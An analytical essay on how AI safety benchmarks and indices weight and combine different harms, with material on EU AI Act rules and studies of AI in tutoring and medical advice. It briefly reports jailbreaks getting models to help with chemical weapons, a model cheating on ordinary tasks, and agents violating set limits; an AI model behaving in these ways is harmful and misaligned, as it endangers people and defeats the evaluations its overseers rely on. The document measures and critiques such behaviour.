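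People will usually answer questions about weights, but their answers are not always useful. Salomon and colleagues asked people in Europe to compare life-saving programmes with health-improving ones, because disability weights can't be fixed relative to death without answers that trade lives against health. They discarded these answers after a separate analysis suggested that they were not valid, and anchored the scale with older data.

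Whether a weight is justified depends partly on whose judgments it reflects. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that ten health experts produced the global weights of 1996 by evaluating 483 health states, and that critics objected to such a small panel. Asking 60,000 members of the public is fairer, but they may know less about deafness than deaf people do. When the city chooses a supplier, officials set the weights, but students, patients and applicants bear the harms. The officials can justify their weights only if they can give those people reasons for them beyond the calculation itself.

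Some evidence suggests that the health surveys measure attitudes people already had. In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) concluded that people across cultures broadly agree about losses of health. The later study's weights correlated with those of 2010 at 0.992, partly because the researchers reused the 2010 answers. Answers also barely changed when respondents imagined a condition lasting a week instead of a lifetime.

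The exact ratios are less stable. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries* reports that weights from a 2019 survey of 37,318 people correlated highly with the global ones, but differed by more than a factor of two for 55 of the 226 health states the two sets shared. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town whose weights also differed significantly from the global set. These results suggest that people share a rough order of health losses, and that the size of the gaps between those losses depends more on the survey and the place.

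The weight for deafness may have changed because the first description left out something important and the second came closer to what people had thought all along. Or people may have had no settled view of how deafness compares with other conditions, and formed a new one from each description. Even if the first explanation is right, the surveys measured what people think about deafness, and people could be mistaken.

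Health is also a favourable case, because respondents compare the two people in only one respect. When the city's officials give the swing in lost terms 50 points, they may be deciding the matter for the first time. That doesn't necessarily make the number a bad basis for choosing a supplier, but it means they can say only that one supplier does less harm than another at the city's published rates. Someone with other defensible rates may have good reason to disagree about which supplier does less harm.

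## How current AI safety scores combine different harms

The city's officials could say that their weights treated one delayed patient as equal to 80 lost terms. Publishers of AI safety scores seldom state such rates, but a reader who knows the scoring method can often work them out.

### Defining harm before measuring it

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI often go straight from a loose idea, such as stereotyping, to a test for it. Social scientists who measure contested ideas such as democracy write an explicit definition before they train annotators or build a classifier. The definition lists what they will count and explains how the counts combine into a measurement.

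Wallach and colleagues apply this to text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She then lists the linguistic patterns that make a text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and adds up how often they occur. A disabled reader might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". He can raise this objection without knowing anything about classifiers, which is one of the main reasons for writing the definition down.

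Adding up the counts is also open to objection, because it implies that comparing people to an object is exactly as demeaning as comparing them to a disease. Wallach and colleagues use the term structural validity for whether a rule for combining counts fits the concept being measured. For harm, whether it fits depends on what Chang calls the covering consideration. If harm means loss of well-being, counting a rude remark and fatal medical advice as one each is wrong. If it means breaches of a content policy, the same rule may be right, but then a low count doesn't show that a model does little damage to people's lives.

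### AILuminate: twelve hazards with equal weight

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe its twelve hazard categories:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
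- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice (electoral, financial, medical or legal)

The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 in each category. A group of AI models then judges whether each response violates the benchmark's policy. The overall score S is the percentage of all responses that do. Since every category has the same number of prompts, this is the plain average of the twelve category scores:

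S = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₂) / 12.

One response that helps a user make nerve gas therefore counts as much as one that defames a living person. Severity within a category also makes no difference, because each response is graded only as violating the policy or not. The weights also depend on how MLCommons divided harms into categories. Three of the twelve categories concern sex, and together they have a quarter of the total weight. If MLCommons had merged them into one category with 1,000 prompts, that category would have had a tenth.

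MLCommons converts the score into a grade by comparing it with the second-best score among chatbots that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A chatbot is Very Good if its violation rate is at most half that of this reference chatbot, Good if it is below 1.5 times the reference rate, Fair if it is below three times and Poor otherwise. Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, which is 0.1 percent, or 12 violations in 12,000 responses. The other thresholds can change when small open models improve, so a chatbot's grade can change even if its answers stay the same.

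The invented results below show what the overall grade allows. Each figure is a number of violating responses.

| System | Weapons | Specialised advice | Other ten categories | Total | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot P | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | Very Good |
| Chatbot Q | 0 | 100 | 40 | 140 | Good |
| Reference | 5 | 120 | 75 | 200 | |

Chatbot P gets the better grade although it helped with weapons 40 times and chatbot Q never did. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and P's grade for weapons would be Poor because it helped with them at eight times the reference rate. A buyer who reads the hazard grades would notice this, but MLCommons designed the overall grade for nontechnical users who want a yes-or-no answer to questions such as whether to buy a system.

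Reynolds points out that components with the same nominal weight can contribute unequally to a total if their variances differ. If nearly every chatbot refuses nearly every request about weapons, but chatbots differ widely in how they give specialised advice, their scores on advice will largely determine their ranking even when the two categories are weighted equally.

AILuminate's specialised advice category also measures less than its name suggests. Its policy allows medical advice that comes with a disclaimer, and annotators are instructed not to judge accuracy. A chatbot could pass after telling the man with chest pain that he has indigestion, as long as it also suggested that he consult a doctor. Correct advice would fail if it lacked a disclaimer. A hospital has to use separate health benchmarks to check whether the advice is right.

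AILuminate leaves out bias as well, so it would not detect a model that rejects applicants because of their sex. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so the benchmark cannot measure the gradual loss of learning when a student relies on a chatbot all year. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge these limits and write that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

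The benchmark has changed little in these respects. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that version 1.1 added French in February 2025. MLCommons still describes the safety benchmark as version 1.0 and still excludes bias, though it has added a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists Chinese among the safety benchmark's languages and reports that 109 models have been tested.

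An AILuminate grade can indicate how often a chatbot breaks a published policy when a user with little skill asks once for something dangerous. This estimate is uncertain because the models that judge the responses often label safe ones as unsafe, and the resulting error can span more than one grade. The grade also doesn't show how a chatbot would respond to skilled attackers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good under normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

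### Leaving contested harms out

The company Artificial Analysis launched a newer composite score on 1 December 2026. It combines five evaluations and balances how often a model refuses harmful requests against how often it answers harmless ones (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Without this balance, a model that refused everything would come first.

The company gives refusals more weight, but a model can still make up for harmful answers by being more helpful elsewhere. Suppose the score were an arithmetic mean in which refusals counted twice as much. A model that refused 90 percent of harmful requests and answered 60 percent of harmless ones would score 80. A model that refused 75 percent and answered 90 percent would also score 80, although it would comply with two and a half times as many harmful requests.

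Artificial Analysis leaves out bias and manipulation because it thinks the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because context plays a large role. It keeps harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as helping with cyberattacks or endangering children. This makes it easier to agree on which responses are bad, but people who agree that both of these harms are wrong may still disagree completely about how much worse one is than the other.

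The omission can also mislead buyers who treat the score as a measure of safety in general. Leaving a harm out gives it a weight of zero, so an employer who chose a résumé screener by this score would ignore discrimination altogether.

### A grade point average for AI companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than models. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain from A to F. The institute converts the letters to the US grade-point scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

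Each expert decided how to weight the evidence. The domain "Current Harms", for example, covers nine indicators, including four sets of benchmark results, watermarking, user privacy and military use. One expert may think that military use matters more than all the rest, while another may rely mainly on the benchmarks. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how the experts weighed these indicators against each other to give OpenAI a C in this domain.

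Averaging also treats the letters as a cardinal scale, on which moving from a D to a C is worth as much as from a B to an A. It lets a strong grade in one domain make up for a weak grade in another. Anthropic received a D+ for existential safety, which covers its strategy for preventing catastrophe from far more capable AI, and a B+ for sharing information. Someone who thinks that no amount of openness makes up for an inadequate strategy has reason to reject the 2.66 average, even if they agree with both grades. Averaging grades avoids the limits that Arrow's theorem places on combining rankings, but it assumes that all seven experts mean the same thing by a B.

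Four of the companies would stay in the same order relative to each other under any positive weights for the six domains. In every domain, Anthropic's published letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's.

The weights matter more for the companies ranked below them. Meta scored 1.32 and the Chinese company Z.ai scored 0.88, but Z.ai received a C− for current harms and Meta only a D−. A reader who cares mostly about current harms could reasonably reverse their order. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba Cloud received the same letter grades in five domains and a better one in the sixth. Rounding in the letter grades could explain this, but a gap of 0.01 is too small to show which company is safer.

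Even the firm part of the ranking concerns how companies behave. The indicators include whistleblower protection, external testing and whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. These are sensible grounds for deciding how far to trust a company, but they do not show whether its model leaves students behind in algebra or reassures patients who should see a doctor.

### Keeping safety out of the average

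Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks such as changing records in a database. They used twelve metrics in four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time, robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, and predictability is whether its confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, is whether the agent respects set limits and how much damage it does when it doesn't. Their overall score leaves safety out:

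reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because serious failures may be too rare to affect it much. If they had averaged all four dimensions, an agent that deleted a customer's records in one task out of 100 would have a safety score of 0.99, which would lower its overall score by only 0.0025. An improvement of 0.01 in consistency would cancel that out. They instead treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint, so better performance elsewhere can't make up for it.

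However, the safety score itself still makes violations of different severity interchangeable. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtracts the result from one. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent with a high-severity violation in one percent of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a low-severity violation in four percent. Four low-severity violations therefore count as much as one high-severity violation. If the researchers had weighted low-severity violations at 0.1, it would have taken ten to match one high-severity violation.

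In practice, the constraint also needs a threshold, because test results vary by chance. An evaluator who rejected every agent whose safety score fell from 0.990 to 0.989 would sometimes reject one because of chance alone.

### Indices built from reported incidents

Other researchers begin with reported harms. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident from zero to five on ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. The ratings are ordinal, so the researchers avoid averaging them.

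They first apply the measure from *AI Harmonics* to each kind of rating separately. It is higher when more incidents have ratings near the top of the scale. They then take all three kinds together. For each type of harm, they count the incidents at each severity level from one to five and calculate a Gini index, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. Here it measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels. The results for five of the ten types were:

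| Type of harm | Severity measure, direct harm | Joint Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

Malicious content ranks first of the ten types of harm on the severity measure and last on the joint index, while environmental harm ranks last on severity and first on the joint index. This happens because the Gini index does not depend on which severity level has the most incidents. The formula would give about 0.462 for a type of harm whether every incident had the lowest rating or every incident had the highest. Environmental harm comes first because nearly all incidents share one rating for it, and the severity measure indicates that this rating is low.

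Giudici and colleagues suggest that types with high values may deserve a closer look when regulators set priorities, but they warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, more victims or greater importance to society. The warning is more convincing than the suggestion, since a regulator who put environmental harm first because of its high value could be responding to many incidents that did the environment almost no damage.

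The index can support a claim about the pattern of ratings in one collection of incidents. Such a collection will miss many harms that are unlikely to be reported as incidents, like a student learning less than she otherwise would have.

### What cheap public scores do well

Before there were common public tests, buyers had little information about how safe models were. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Developers that reported safety results generally chose their own narrow sets of tests. HELM Safety ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models and published the results, so a small clinic can consult them without running thousands of prompts itself. The Future of Life Institute now uses HELM Safety as one of its indicators.

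Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using statistical methods that exam designers developed to find the most informative questions. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough, which cut testing costs by 97 to 99 percent.

The same analysis supports reporting more than one number. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A model that refuses strictly but often says false things could get the same total as a more truthful one that refuses less. Reporting a score for each factor would show this difference with little extra work. But these statistical factors describe only how models differ, not how much a falsehood matters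 compared with a dangerous answer.

A single score is easiest to justify when it measures a single hazard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the figure was 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both figures measure the same kind of event, so they can be compared without weighting different harms. The attacks succeeded about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon. That model also cheated in 8 percent of runs on a separate test of ordinary tasks. Combining its two rates into one score would require a judgement about how bad cheating is compared with helping with chemical weapons.

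Training a model to do better on one hazard can make it do worse on another. Stanford HAI reports studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. If a developer trains a model to do well on the chemical test, someone has to keep testing it on the other hazards.

Public scores also help track changes over time. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, which makes it easier to see that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. But a stable total can hide changes in its parts. Reynolds discusses experiments that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, but results on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, because gains on some cancelled losses on others.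 A chatbot's overall safety grade could likewise stay the same after an update that made its answers about self-harm more dangerous and its answers about living people less defamatory.

Reynolds thinks local evidence can often replace the benchmark when a decision is about one particular use. A law firm can sample its own research requests and count the errors that remain after its lawyers check the drafts. A hospital could do the same with patients' questions and record how many people delay care. The hospital could use such a study without first deciding how its patients' delays compare with lost learning in a school, though the study would not show that the model is safe in general.

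## The case for keeping harms separate by context

A hospital that studies only its own patients' delays can act on the results without comparing them with anyone else's losses. Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) think this kind of separation matters, and in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* they criticise the lists that evaluators use to sort the possible social harms of generative AI. One list includes "community erasure", trust in the media and intellectual property. Grouping these suggests that people can trade one for another, and in practice the developer decides which to fix, although the losses fall on other people.

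### Context, incommensurability and power

One of Berman and colleagues' three premises is that a model's effects depend on how and where people use it. For example, a wrong answer about chest pain does little damage in a medical school, where a lecturer corrects it, but may kill a man alone at home. From the three premises, they conclude that predictions about social effects are difficult and unverifiable, and that every taxonomy is incomplete. They also point out that researchers write separate taxonomies for image generators, speech generators and agents, which makes the technology look like the main cause of harm. They invite readers to imagine taxonomies for different social contexts instead.

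Another premise is that some effects are incommensurable. The paper doesn't define the word, but it cites Espinoza's work on risks that people cannot compare, so "incommensurable" may mean "incomparable" here.

The remaining premise is that whoever chooses what to measure exercises power. Proponents argue that the dominance of cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy has led people to express the environment's worth in money. A standard AI evaluation could have a similar influence. If buyers rely on a safety score that leaves out bias, developers have less reason to work on bias.

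They conclude from these premises that governance should come before prediction. In their view, governments and affected communities should monitor systems in use and deliberate about how to balance the systems' effects, and taxonomies should serve only as an input. They leave the practical details to later work.

The premise about context supports only part of this conclusion. We can know that a chatbot that misses heart attacks is dangerous without a trial in a particular clinic. Monitoring also requires measurement, since a hospital board has to define a delay and count the cases to find out whether a chatbot delays care.

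### Better language technology or control of language data

The main example concerns Indigenous languages. Many developers assume that everyone should be able to use language technology in their first language. Evaluators therefore look for languages in which a model performs badly, and one way to improve its performance is to collect more data in those languages. But some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about managing their cultural knowledge, including language data, so that they can pass it on to the next generation.

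Suppose a speech recogniser mishears 30 percent of words in an Indigenous language and 5 percent in English. The community that speaks the language holds 400 hours of recordings of its elders. If the developer trains the recogniser on these recordings, its error rate in the language will fall to 15 percent, but the community will lose control over who uses the elders' stories.

Probably no unit measures the value of both fewer errors and control over the stories, so the example supports incommensurability, but it does not show that the two values are incomparable. If the recordings reduced the error rate only from 30 to 29.9 percent, giving up control of them would clearly be a bad exchange. Communities that put control ahead of access have also ranked the two, at least for their own case. To show incomparability, someone would have to rule out any such ranking, as well as parity and vagueness,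 which Berman and colleagues don't attempt.

The example may instead show disagreement. The developer thinks access matters more and the community thinks control does, so both believe the two can be ranked. They may also be judging by different considerations, such as equal service for users and the survival of a culture. People within the community may disagree too. A young woman learning the language in a distant city may want the recogniser more than her grandfather does.

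The example is most convincing as a case about authority. Berman and colleagues say that AI practitioners are badly placed to balance such effects, and that doing so involves "value-laden decisions that require community leadership". This could be true even if the two values had a common unit. A surgeon may know that an operation is best for a patient and still need her consent. The developer would need the community's permission even if everyone agreed that the better recogniser was worth more than control of the recordings. The community has a claim to decide because the recordings belong to it and its members will live with the result, and incomparability alone would not give it that claim.

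In this case, the same community would gain the recogniser and lose control of the recordings. But switching from invented model A to invented model B helps students at the expense of patients and applicants, so the rule that the affected community should decide does not settle which of these groups has the final word.

### Measuring harm where it happens

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues also think context matters, but in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) they call for better measurement. They write that evaluations "cannot be 'one size fits all'" and want AI evaluators to learn three lessons from fields such as medicine and car safety: measures should track performance in real use, evaluators should keep refining those measures, and institutions should support the work.

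COVID-19 vaccines show why testing has to continue after release. Reports to a US database helped researchers discover that some people developed heart inflammation after vaccination. The discovery led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. An average over everyone vaccinated would have made the problem look smaller.

What people measure can change, as it has in car safety. The industry first blamed drivers for accidents, then asked how well cars protected their occupants. European rules later covered pedestrians and cyclists too. An evaluator of tutoring models might similarly start by counting wrong answers and later also measure how much students remember once they stop using the tutor.

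Evaluating even one kind of harm may require several methods. For misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues suggest checking a model's output for accuracy, studying whether people believe it, and examining how it spreads through the wider system. They report that by December 2023 less than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system, and less than 10 percent considered the broader context.

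Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Measuring What Matters*, a review of 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics. About 57 percent of the measures assessed the model, 43 percent assessed its output, and only a quarter assessed the interaction between the user and the output, with some measures falling into more than one group. The review includes only papers collected by February 2024.

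Measuring harm in context is slow and expensive. Even a standard test of 30 models in 2022, which did not follow anyone over time, cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models. A study that follows students for a school year may end after the developer has replaced the model.

The arguments for context-based evaluation mainly support better entries in a harm profile. They do not rule out adding those entries up, since a city could apply published weights to harms it has measured in its own schools, clinics and job centres. A single context may already have a common unit, such as lives saved in road safety. The US road safety agency estimated that more than 613,000 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012.

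### Hard choices among stakeholders

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) had earlier applied Chang's idea of parity to disputes over AI. Chang developed the idea for one person or authority weighing several options, and Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they are reinterpreting it for groups with different interests and unequal power. They argue that when options are on a par, developers can't settle the matter by technical means, and the people affected need to deliberate about what the system is for.

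However, a dispute between groups is not necessarily a case of parity. Suppose a job centre must choose between a screening model that makes fewer mistakes and one that explains its rejections. Employers want the first and applicants want the second, and neither group finds the choice hard. Their disagreement does not show that the models are on a par, since one group may be wrong.

Dobbe and colleagues also say that hard choices need deliberation to make the options "technically commensurable". By deliberating, the job centre can agree on a rate of exchange between errors and explanations, but that rate, like the city's weights, may be decided rather than measured.

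Dobbe and colleagues connect three approaches to AI with three theories of vagueness. Those who believe that a precise answer exists, called epistemicists, try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Those who believe that values are incomparable may refuse a system altogether, as some critics do with facial recognition. Those who think the problem lies in how communities use words work on definitions of fairness and tests for bias. Dobbe and colleagues find each approach incomplete. The first connection is loose, because epistemicists also hold that nobody can find the precise answer, so watching more behaviour would not reveal it.

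Their most useful proposal does not depend on any of these theories. Following Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as a sign that something is wrong with the current design. They want developers to make commitments to the people affected and keep channels open for objections. A rejected applicant who complains may reveal a harm that no evaluator had listed, whether or not anyone can rank it.

### How EU law treats the three contexts

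The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates particular uses of AI and does not assign each model a total harm score. *High-risk AI systems*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two routes into the Act's high-risk category. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education and employment. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

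Annex III of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists recruitment as a high-risk use. In education, it includes systems that use students' results to steer their learning and systems that monitor students for cheating during tests. The European Commission's service desk adds examples such as software that assigns students to schools or matches applicants to apprenticeships.

Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines how a system could affect rights such as non-discrimination. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and a few other users. It covers most systems on the Annex III list, but not those that are high-risk only because of Annex I.

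The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The three contexts now compare as follows:

| Context | Example of a high-risk use | Rules apply from | Rights assessment under Article 27 |
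|---|---|---|---|
| Education | A tutor that evaluates students and steers their learning | 2 December 2027 | Required of public schools |
| Employment | A model that screens job applicants | 2 December 2027 | Required of public job centres, but not of most private employers |
| Health | AI in a medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | Not required on this basis alone |

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

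The categories depend on a system's intended use, so they can miss the harms in the running examples. A general chatbot that does a student's exercises for her probably falls outside the education category, because nobody is using it to evaluate her. A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain that he has indigestion may fall outside the medical rules if it is not a medical device. The exact limits may still change. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission opened a consultation on them in May 2026.

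### Whether one right can offset another

Article 27 neither requires nor explicitly forbids a total score. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero makes the clearest argument against offsetting. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), he proposes rating the risk to each affected right separately, from low to very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many of the people at risk it could reach, how grave it is and how hard it would be to reverse. He accepts that researchers could combine the ratings into one index, but argues that this conflicts with the law, which treats each right independently. For example, a credit scoring system that discriminates is not acceptable just because it protects personal data well.

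This approach has begun to appear in practical guidance. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is an advisory note for EU-funded researchers, which the Commission hosts but which is not official EU guidance. Its method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The Catalan data protection authority has released a free tool that also rates each right separately on four levels, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). The official questionnaire is still a draft, and the European Commission asks for public comment on it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

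Some trade-offs remain even when rights are kept separate. A screening model might put thousands of women at a slight disadvantage or shut 20 women out of work entirely. Both affect the right to non-discrimination, and an assessor who gives that right a single risk level has to decide how to combine the number of people affected with the severity of the harm.

When rights conflict, courts use a balancing test to decide which interest prevails. Mantelero places this test after the separate assessment of each right. A serious effect on one right may be acceptable if a competing interest prevails, but the assessor still has to record it as serious.

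The 2026 amendment, for example, allows employers to process data about applicants' ethnicity, which EU law normally protects strictly, to test a screening model for ethnic discrimination. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Lawmakers have therefore allowed limits on one right to protect another under stated conditions, without specifying how much privacy a given reduction in discrimination is worth.

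### Setting priorities without a total

The main objection to keeping harms separate is that someone will compare them anyway. A developer has to decide whether to release a model that has become safer for patients and worse for students. A regulator with 20 inspectors has to divide them among schools, clinics and employers. If it sends ten to the clinics and four to the schools, it has set priorities, even if its reports never compare the harms. The AI Act also ranks contexts coarsely by classifying some uses as high-risk and others not.

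This is an especially serious problem for Berman and colleagues. If choosing what to measure is an exercise of power, so is choosing how to divide the inspectors. A regulator that publishes three separate profiles but divides its staff in private can more freely favour one group than a regulator that publishes its weights.

People can set priorities openly without measuring every harm in a common unit. Suppose a regulator calls a panel of parents, patients and jobseekers. The panel ranks harms in clinics first because a fatal delay cannot be undone, harms in hiring second because rejected applicants rarely learn that a model made a mistake, and harms in schools third because teachers can often help students catch up. A parent who thinks teachers do not notice the lost learning can challenge the last reason, and the panel can record her dissent and revisit the question after a year.

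The panel compared the harms without measuring them on a common scale, so its method is compatible with incommensurability. If some of the harms were incomparable, the panel would need another way to justify its choice.

Deliberation counts as accountable only if it happens before the decision. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, applies this principle to rights assessments, which it says must inform decisions about using a system and not merely justify them afterwards. The guide also warns against reducing these assessments to a checklist. Whoever chooses the panel's members has power too, since a panel of eight parents and one jobseeker may rank harms differently from a panel with another mix of members.

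Panels can also contradict themselves from one year to the next and waste resources, as the ministry did with its two repairs. A record of past reasons would help, but some decisions require amounts as well as a ranking. To divide 20 inspectors among sectors, the panel has to judge how much good one more would do in each, and its members may find it easier to agree on a rough range of exchange rates between harms than to argue about every post.

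## Which harms in education, health and employment can be ranked

The panel of parents, patients and jobseekers ranked harms in clinics first and harms in schools last, for reasons that depend on how AI models affect people. Recent studies of tutoring, medical advice and résumé screening make it possible to rank many particular harms, but they give little support for ranking one whole context above another, since each contains both large and small harms.

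### What students know after the tool is gone

Students may solve more exercises with a chatbot and still learn less, so the most useful trials test them later without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind with nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with a version of GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT, some with a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

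During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had access. A student who would have scored 60 out of 100, for example, would score about 50. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented the loss. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they could learn, so those who fell behind may not have noticed.

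Giving students AI does not generally harm their learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in some randomly chosen rooms and banned it in others, then tested everyone without it. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher straight away (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 standard deviations). A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary. Across 14 other studies, the average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

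How students use the tool seems to explain much of the difference. A week later, students who had the AI write for them scored 0.24 standard deviations below those without AI. But they made up only 9 percent of the AI users, so the result could easily be due to chance, and students who choose to delegate may differ from the others. Six experiments provide better evidence because they randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, steering students away from just taking answers raised their later scores.

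Contractor and Reyes also kept study time almost equal, so their result leaves out any harm caused by students finishing early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which participants did worse once the AI was gone and were more likely to give up.

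Purpose-built tutors have done better. *StudentBench* (2026), with 2,383 students, found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI platform with ordinary revision for GCSE science, an exam English pupils take at about 16. Pupils with the platform averaged 13.95 marks and the others 11.39, but more of the comparison group dropped out before the final test, which may have biased the result.

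### From dangerous advice to harmed patients

In medicine, researchers often assess the advice instead of what happens to patients. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and added 1,000 variants. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions (4,249 in all), such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, by how much harm a patient could suffer if a doctor took the action or failed to take it.

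Individual AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of these errors were omissions, such as not recommending an urgent test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Whether an AI adviser adds harm therefore depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. A model that makes severe errors in a tenth of cases could help people who would otherwise see nobody and endanger people who would otherwise see a good specialist.

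A model's average score can also hide its worst answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading that 262 physicians helped develop. Leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower.

People may not follow good advice, or may never receive it because they leave out a symptom. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. Each participant used one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the chatbots named a relevant condition in less than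 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. They were no better at choosing care than the people who used their usual methods, and worse at naming conditions.

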